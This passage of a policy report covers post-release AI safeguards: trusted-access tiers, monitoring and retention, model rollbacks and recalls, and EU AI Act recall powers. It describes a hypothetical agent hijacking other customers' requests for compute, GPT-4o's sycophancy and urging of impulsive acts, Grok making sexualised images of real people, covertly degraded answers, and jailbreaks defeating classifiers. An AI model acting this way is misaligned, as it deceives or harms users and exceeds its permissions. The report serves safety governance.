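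The middle tier favours established companies. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent work. A capable new firm could meet none of these requirements. By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. That exclusion is sensible because Anthropic can't easily identify those customers.

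Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. However, Red Team Access covers developing offensive tools, so verified testers can apparently do some work in Fable 5's prohibited category. In July, Anthropic still ruled out unblocking prohibited uses of its Opus and Sonnet models through a self-serve application.

Even a quick review interrupts a user's work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocked his request and directed him to the programme. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he registered.

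A provider can also give users a restricted model's output without letting them prompt it. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 or a successor to scan customers' code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Claude Enterprise customers can use the product without joining the verification programme. The product helps organisations that only want to repair their own code, but not testers who need to show that an attack works.

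OpenAI emphasised checking individuals more from the start. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified identities automatically, and in April it added higher tiers for people who could authenticate themselves as defenders. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained further for cyber work. In August OpenAI expanded a programme called Daybreak and gave it two tiers, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as the tier for defensive tasks and Daybreak Red as the tier for more advanced defence and for offensive work.

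OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on several of its models but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. The Red tier reduces Astra's refusals too. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, requires a further approval. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to select Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks.

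ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on RemoteExploitBench, a test of remote attacks. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all. The results show how much a customer's permissions matter, but they don't measure how well Astra would have done without its safeguards.

Some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their argument is good when a downloadable model can already do the blocked task, because the restriction then affects only people who follow the rules. It is weaker when only the restricted model can do the task, because giving everyone access would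 also help attackers.

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model avoids relying on a classifier to recognise each dangerous request from the public, but it also denies people the model's harmless uses. With Fable 5 and Astra, the public can use most of each model's capabilities, and the provider accepts the risk that some attackers will get past the safeguards.

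### Trusted access for biology

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Researchers who need more access can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme first offered Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, and Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. It also offers Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Access covers only the approved subject, so a biologist in the programme remains subject to the other safeguards, and a security team with cyber access gets no additional help with biology.

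Deciding whom to trust is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show written permission from the owner of the target, but a pathogen has no owner who could authorise research on it. The provider therefore has to rely more on the researcher's institution and stated purpose. That favours people at well-known universities and companies over independent scientists, and gives little protection against a malicious employee of a respected laboratory.

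### Restrictions added after release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set most of these limits at launch, before customers depended on the blocked capability. Later restrictions can break products that already work. Anthropic allowed for this in Fable 5.1 by blocking only new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation with the record of Claude's thinking left in place. Distillers had used this function to extract that thinking. Anthropic plans to remove the function for all accounts in future models.

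Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries before the June suspension of Mythos 5, but Anthropic first restored access to a set of US organisations. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it appeared in September, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

In January 2026, public pressure forced xAI to restrict image generation in Grok. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Women who found altered pictures of themselves complained, and journalists, researchers and regulators in several countries took up the issue.

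On 9 January, xAI stopped free users from generating images through Grok's replies on X, but they could still do so in the separate Grok app. The British government objected that limiting the feature to paying subscribers made creating unlawful images a premium service. Within two days, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as free users. It also promised to stop users from generating such images where they were illegal.

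Reuters reporters tested Grok after the second change. Its public account was producing fewer of these images, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented. The first restriction had limited who could make the images, although the problem was the images themselves. The second limited the images, but evidently did not work everywhere people could use the model.

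### Monitoring and customers' data

Access restrictions need monitoring because someone who would misuse the model can gain control of a trusted account. However, some businesses insist on zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms, for example, may handle information that only certain people are allowed to see.

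A provider that keeps no records can't search them for slow attacks, such as the espionage and data extortion campaigns that Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as examples. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required all customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could examine material that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule difficult to accept.

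At the start of September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings directly to the customer. The customer's own staff investigate, and Anthropic's employees are not required to review anything.

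Customers using Mythos and Fable 5.1 must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they now keep it in their own cloud, as The Stack explains. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents this change as a retreat after pressure from businesses. Anthropic promises the same privacy as zero data retention. That is true in the sense that Anthropic does not hold the data, but an intruder could still steal the customer's copy.

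EFS should work well when the customer is the victim, because a bank warned about a stolen key, for example, will want to cancel it. EFS will work less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning may go to the people responsible. Anthropic also wants to connect suspicious activity across accounts, but its announcement does not explain how it would do this when an attacker uses accounts at several companies, each with its own storage.

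EFS was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications, according to *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored conversations that it could search for signs of a slower attack. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse.

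### Hidden restrictions

When Fable 5 blocks a cyber or biology request, the user sees a notice that another model is answering. At launch, Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing specialised chips, and intended users not to notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation in the model's 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or training it slightly further. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

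The company's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. Keeping the safeguards secret has a practical advantage, because a determined competitor who sees a refusal learns which requests to reword.

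Users of a secretly weakened model can't tell whether a bad answer is a deliberate limit or an ordinary error. A researcher who gets poor code for a training system might blame the question, the model or their own understanding, and spend days looking for a fault that Anthropic introduced on purpose. A published comparison of models could also be wrong without its authors knowing. False positives are especially hard to correct, because people whose harmless requests trigger the safeguard don't know there is anything to report.

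Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports immediate objections from open-model researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection would also apply to a restriction that Anthropic disclosed.

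On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible. It did not promise to remove them, and it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

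## Rolling back or recalling a model

A safeguard update or an access restriction leaves the faulty model in service, so most customers can keep working. This is a good reason to try these measures first. Sometimes they aren't enough, and the provider has to go back to an earlier version or switch the model off.

### When a narrower action is not enough

Classifiers work best when the danger lies in a particular subject. They can block questions about nerve agents, but they can do little about a model that flatters its users, invents facts or exceeds its instructions, because these faults can appear in any conversation. The faults come from the model's weights, and the quickest way to replace those is to go back to a version that the provider has already served.

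A narrower action may also be inadequate when a repair is far off. A restriction that stops four attacks in five might be acceptable for a few days, but over several months attackers have time to work out which requests still get through and to tell each other.

If harm is already under way, the provider may not have time to find a measure that affects only those responsible. The provider can close a customer's account if that customer is using the model to attack a hospital, but if the attack comes from accounts that look like all the others, only measures that affect everyone will stop it.

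O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which every measure short of removing all access fails. Somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to write attacks on the filters of another company's model, which is served through an API. The company's engineers can't repair the filters as fast as new attacks arrive, and users start getting dangerous biological information from its model. The company considers keeping the service open for vetted customers and testers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to help attackers break into those accounts, so the company removes all access. The case was speculative in 2023, but automated techniques can now produce universal jailbreaks.

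### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The problem arose in training, during which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

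Before the release, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, though user approval is a poor way to detect flattery because people tend to enjoy being flattered. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

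By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a fault that harmed one user in 100,000 could have harmed several thousand.

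OpenAI could roll back the model within days because it had a recent version whose behaviour it already knew. But it had combined several changes in one model, including some meant to improve memory and provide fresher data, and the rollback removed those too.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. These changes are sensible, but they cover how OpenAI prepares and announces launches and don't settle what would trigger another rollback.

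### What company policies promise after release

Companies' general safety policies are also more detailed about the period before release than after it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. METR's list of common elements has no entry for withdrawing a model that customers already use.

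Nine companies also say when they will evaluate their models, and these plans typically include tests after deployment. A company may therefore have promised to look for new dangers in a released model without promising any particular response if it finds one.

In the version of its policy that METR examined, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a jailbreak later defeats the safeguards, OpenAI would arguably break this promise by continuing to serve the model. But a company under commercial pressure could answer that the promise covers only the decision to launch.

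The triggers are only moderately precise. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline is fixed, but people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. Scores are harder to dispute, but they cover only what the benchmarks test.

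These thresholds are also the wrong test for a recall, because they measure a model's capabilities. A provider may knowingly release a model with dangerous capabilities because its safeguards seem adequate, so the important question after release is whether those safeguards still work. Anthropic's promise to respond quickly to the most severe jailbreaks is closer to a suitable test because it applies when safeguards fail, but it does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing the model.

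Tech Policy Press (2024) criticized the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lacking clear and detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had committed to developing procedures for severe jailbreaks in deployed models, but gave no further details. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic has since replaced both the version Tech Policy Press criticized and the one METR examined.

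O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more specific trigger, under which the provider would call an emergency meeting if it had evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The same would apply if someone had used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism, so the provider would not have to wait for an actual weapon. They also want staff to be able to act when no trigger applies, because nobody can list every danger beforehand. If triggers are set too low, staff learn to ignore the frequent false alarms, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

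### Comparing the costs

A provider choosing between a restriction and a recall can start with a rough calculation of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose engineers need five days to repair a fault, and the expected harm is $1 million a day if nothing changes. A restriction would remove 80% of the harm and cost $0.3 million a day. A recall would remove all of it and cost $4 million a day.

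| Choice | Remaining harm per day | Cost of the action per day | Total over five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1M | None | $5M |
| Restrict access | $0.2M | $0.3M | $2.5M |
| Recall the model | None | $4M | $20M |

The restriction is the cheapest choice here. To see when that changes, let H be the expected harm per day, in millions of dollars, if the provider does nothing. The restriction is better than doing nothing when

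0.2H + 0.3 < H, which means H > 0.375

and a recall is better than the restriction when

4 < 0.2H + 0.3, which means H > 18.5

A recall would therefore be the best choice only if the daily harm exceeded $18.5 million. That threshold depends heavily on how much of the harm the restriction removes. If the restriction removed only half, the threshold would be $7.4 million a day. If it removed a tenth, as it might when the fault is in the model itself, the threshold would fall to about $4.1 million.

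The length of the repair doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies all three totals equally, but it would matter in practice. Some of the work in a recall, such as moving customers to another model and back, is the same however long the recall lasts, so a recall makes little sense for a fault that engineers can fix in an hour. Customers who would wait five days may also leave permanently if the recall lasts a month.

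The calculation can mislead because the probabilities are guesses. An expected harm of $1 million a day could come from a one in 1,000 daily chance of a $1 billion disaster. If the true chance is one in 50, the expected harm is $20 million a day and a recall is the best choice. No provider has the data to tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The totals also combine the losses of outsiders, who suffer most of the harm, with those of the provider, which bears much of the cost of acting. Suppose the provider expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Doing nothing then costs it $0.1 million a day, and the restriction costs it $0.32 million. If it considered only its own losses, it would leave the fault alone, even though the restriction would halve the total cost. It would prefer a recall to the restriction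 only if the harm exceeded $185 million a day. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in the decision and to agree on triggers before anyone knows how expensive it will be to follow them.

### Carrying out a recall

Someone must have the authority to order a recall at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to develop an antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the agent intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with its own. From one in the morning, customers receive answers unrelated to their questions. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends the model for everyone except a short list of essential users. By five, analysts have worked out that somebody or something has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader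 of the security team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon's customer service staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. A mistaken recall of a popular language model would do more damage than a brief stop on a production line, so a provider might let any analyst impose a temporary restriction but leave a recall to the manager on duty. A government may also press a provider to withdraw a model, as happened before the suspension of Fable 5.

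Staff should preserve the evidence before they change anything, unless this would delay stopping serious harm. They must save the exact weights, system prompt, classifier settings and relevant logs, and turn off any automatic deletion, or they may be unable to reproduce the fault later. The provider has to ask customers with zero data retention to save their own records. The first notes should separate what staff saw from what they think it means, so that an observation such as "The agent sent these requests" is still useful if the first explanation turns out to be wrong. Destroying a dangerous model, one of the measures O'Brien and colleagues list, should wait until investigators have what they need.

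Before offering an earlier version, the provider has to check it for the same fault. In the antiviral case, the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could behave the same way. An earlier version may also need its own safeguards, because some classifiers work with only one model and older classifiers may miss newer jailbreaks. If the earlier version handles less text at once, customers' longest prompts will fail.

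All customers need notice, some more urgently than others. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the provider first contact safety-critical users, such as the developers of mental health services, to explain the problem and discuss replacements. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. To know whom to contact first, the provider needs an up-to-date record of what its customers use the model for. The notice should list the model names that have stopped working and give the time of the next update, without describing a jailbreak that might work elsewhere.

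The provider must also make sure every reseller withdraws its copy. A contract that obliges a cloud partner to withdraw the model helps only if the provider knows where the copies are, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping records of who has the full model and which machines run it. Once partners report that they have finished, engineers should send test requests to each platform, including under any other names it uses for the model.

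When recalling a model, a provider can easily overlook the fine-tuned versions that customers have made by training it further on their own data. These often run on the provider's machines under separate names. They start from the recalled weights and may have the same fault, so the provider should withdraw them as well or prove that they are safe. Their owners face more work than other customers because they can't transfer the extra training to an earlier model. They have to repeat it, which they can do only if they kept the data.

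Agents may be in the middle of tasks when the recall begins. Stopping one halfway through moving a company's records could leave some records duplicated and others missing. If the danger comes from outside users, the provider can refuse new tasks and let existing ones reach a safe stopping point. If the agents themselves are doing harm, the provider should stop them immediately, cancel their access to customers' systems and tell customers which tasks are incomplete. Programs that an agent has already started on a customer's machines will keep running until the customer stops them.

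When a provider recalls a model, it should write down the conditions for restoring it, before customers start pressing for its return. At a minimum, the conditions should require that outside testers have tried and failed to break the repair. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which stopping was much easier than restarting. The sponsoring company or an independent safety board could pause a trial over a participant's illness, but the trial could resume only after an investigation and a review by regulators. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime can push a provider to restore a dangerous model too soon, and they recommend that such contracts include exceptions for emergencies.

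### What a recall cannot undo

A recall stops a model from producing new answers, but it doesn't retrieve the old ones. An attacker keeps any list of vulnerabilities the model found, flawed code it wrote stays in customers' products, and people may already have acted on its bad advice. If the provider has logs, it can warn some of those affected.

Other developers may also have trained models on the recalled model's answers. The provider has no control over these models, which keep whatever abilities they acquired and possibly some of the faults. Even without such copying, a downloadable model may soon match the recalled model's abilities, in which case the recall will only have delayed the danger.

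A provider can lose control of a model's weights even if it restricts access to them. When Meta released Llama in February 2023, it required researchers to apply for access. A week later, according to VentureBeat (2023), someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta could then no longer recall the model, although it could still refuse new applicants.

### Gemma and Galactica

On 31 October 2025, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building and testing applications. Gemma is a family of small models whose weights developers can download, and people could still use it elsewhere. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had complained that Gemma answered a question about her by inventing a criminal allegation and links to fake news articles.

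Google explained that AI Studio is a tool for developers, but that other people had been using Gemma there to answer factual questions, according to VentureBeat. Google said it had never intended this use and wanted to prevent confusion. Gemma remained available through the API, and developers kept the copies they had downloaded. By the definitions used here, this was an access restriction, even though Google removed the model completely from one product.

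In her first letter, Blackburn asked Google to list the measures it would take to remove the defamatory material from Gemma. Removing such material is harder than deleting an article, because a language model generates a new answer each time.

Blackburn wrote again on 21 November. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a statement from her office, quotes her argument that removing Gemma from AI Studio had contained nothing because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She said Google had acknowledged that developers still had full access but considered the removal sufficient.

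Blackburn was right that the model remained in circulation. But the removal closed the route non-developers had been using to ask Gemma for facts, which was the problem Google said it wanted to solve. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not produce a false allegation when asked the same question. This suggests that Google could have prevented that answer, but one question is little evidence of how often Gemini's other answers are false. She demanded that Google shut down its AI models until it could control them. That would have affected services on Google's machines, including ones that had not made the mistake, and left the downloaded copies of Gemma running.

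After the removal, VentureBeat asked Google for more information but did not learn whether developers' existing AI Studio projects that used Gemma had been saved. A provider that withdraws a model should at least let customers export their work.

Meta had gone through something similar three years earlier. In November 2022 it released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science trained on material that included 48 million papers. Scientists soon found that it wrote convincing nonsense, sometimes citing nonexistent papers and attributing them to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote on Twitter that in all his tests it "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported that the service also returned nothing for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of its filters.

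Meta took down the Galactica demonstration on 17 November, after three days. It said the pause was "for now" and that the models remained available to researchers. The Conversation noted that anyone could still use the code. A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the company had acted to keep people from using Galactica while misunderstanding what it was. She said the public had treated a research project as a product for writing scientific papers. Meta had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, and Pineau said the company would now manage such a release differently.

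### The dangers of a sudden shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues observe that Galactica and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours in 2016, were taken offline before other businesses depended on them. Switching off an established model is much riskier because it can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause serious economic damage or deaths. As more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, the risk of switching it off grows, and so does the pressure on the provider to keep it running.

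O'Brien and colleagues' main remedy is to prepare a backup with each safety-critical customer. The backup might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. The provider could also keep the model available to essential users. They add that it would be safer not to rely on AI at all in some areas, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Contracts should require these backups, but a customer can sign a contract and never build a backup that works. The contract may still shield the provider from a lawsuit, but no one is protected from the shutdown. Asking critical customers to run on their backups for an hour, at an agreed time, would be a better test than reading their plans.

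The provider should also estimate the cost of refunds before launch, so that an unexpected bill doesn't discourage a necessary recall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that individual subscribers might receive credits, while businesses might receive compensation for their losses. They also mention that shipping companies pool money to cover one another's large losses. AI companies could use a similar fund to compensate members that had to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, since a company that expects others to share its losses has less reason to test carefully before release.

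Even with generous compensation, a cautious company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less cautious one whose model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest making companies liable if they fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly.

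## What the law requires and who can order a recall

In the European Union, a regulator can now require a company to withdraw or recall a language model. No agency in the United States has a general power to do this. The federal government used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to bring about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these focus on planning and reporting.

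### How a finding becomes an order in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

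Suppose a software company builds a medical assistant on another company's model and finds a serious jailbreak that the provider ignores. The software company can complain under Article 89, which gives this right to downstream providers, the Act's term for downstream developers. According to the text of the Article on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the provider has broken them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must identify themselves and encourages them to attach evidence. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially but gives no deadline for answering them.

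A software company that complains about a model it has built on must allege that the provider broke a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Showing that a jailbreak works isn't enough. An independent researcher who has built nothing on the model can't file this kind of complaint. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes a general form, but that form excludes breaches of the rules for models. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

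A researcher with no right to complain could instead try to persuade the scientific panel to alert the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes the panel as a body of 60 independent experts that advises the office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to allege that anyone broke the law, so an alert suits a newly discovered jailbreak better than a complaint does. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the panel's members must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office may then investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to.

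An investigation would probably begin with a request for information. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to demand a provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, and to set a deadline for supplying it. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access available to the provider's own employees. This is much more access than most outside testers have. The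 Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, a requirement that could affect many commercial testing firms.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it requires more evidence to request a mitigation such as a better classifier than to request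 a recall. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably require any recall to be proportionate, but the text gives providers little idea of what would lead to one.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission still depends on the provider to carry out the measure, because it has no technical means to do so itself.

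Most cases will probably end before the Commission orders a recall. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and take no further action. If the provider breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings to impose a fine. The Commission also holds less formal compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice", so a provider with a faulty classifier is more likely to negotiate a safeguard update than to receive a recall order.

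Article 94 also gives providers the safeguards in the EU's general law on market surveillance, which normally allow a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul an order, but the order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

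Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before opening fine proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach but has not yet been fully examined.

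This emergency power may be open to challenge. It appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to take a model off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already contains that power and that the regulation only makes it available sooner. The power also requires an apparent infringement, so it may not cover a provider that complies with the Act but whose model becomes dangerous because someone invents a new kind of jailbreak.

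The first publicly reported use of any of these powers came in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) adds that the Commission did not name the companies and had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. When that report was published on 9 September, the Commission had not announced any order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

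### What "recall" means in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after it has been made available to deployers, the organisations and people that use it professionally. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. With an ordinary product, a withdrawal stops shops from selling it, while a recall covers items that people have already taken home.

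Both definitions refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 refers to recalling a *model*. The Act distinguishes the two, and a model becomes part of a system when somebody builds a product around it. The Commission would presumably apply the definitions to models by analogy. If it orders the recall of a model, the provider clearly has to stop serving it, but it is less clear whether the medical software company in the earlier example has to do anything, since its system may continue to work with another model.

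Withdrawal and recall are also hard to distinguish for a model served through an API. The provider could stop accepting new customers while continuing to serve existing ones, which would resemble taking a product off sale. But the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use, and a provider arguably supplies its model again with every request. On that reading, a withdrawal would cut off existing customers too. An order could avoid this ambiguity by specifying which accounts, functions and platforms it covers.

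The Act also defines recall more broadly than this report does, because "any measure" that takes a system out of service could include a temporary suspension. However, the Act applies to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking European customers while still serving everyone else. The order would then be a restriction on access by location.

### Reporting serious incidents

According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The report must include possible corrective measures.

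The Commission's Code of Practice turns that phrase into deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed because following it is an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the deadline depends on the type of incident.

| What the model was involved in | Initial report due within |
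|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after the initial report the provider must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases, and give users, downstream developers and others a clear way to report them. The Code therefore requires a reporting channel for serious incidents, but not for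 jailbreaks in general.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious injury or major damage. If a researcher shows that a model will explain how to make a chemical weapon, the provider probably doesn't have to report the finding within these deadlines unless it involves a breach or leads to actual harm. The law would therefore require a report only after the best time to act had passed. The separate duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks partly fills this gap, but it sets no deadline for telling the AI Office about a jailbreak.

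According to act legal, the Commission says a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. This should reduce the fear that a written record will help someone sue, but it doesn't stop a court from reading the report.

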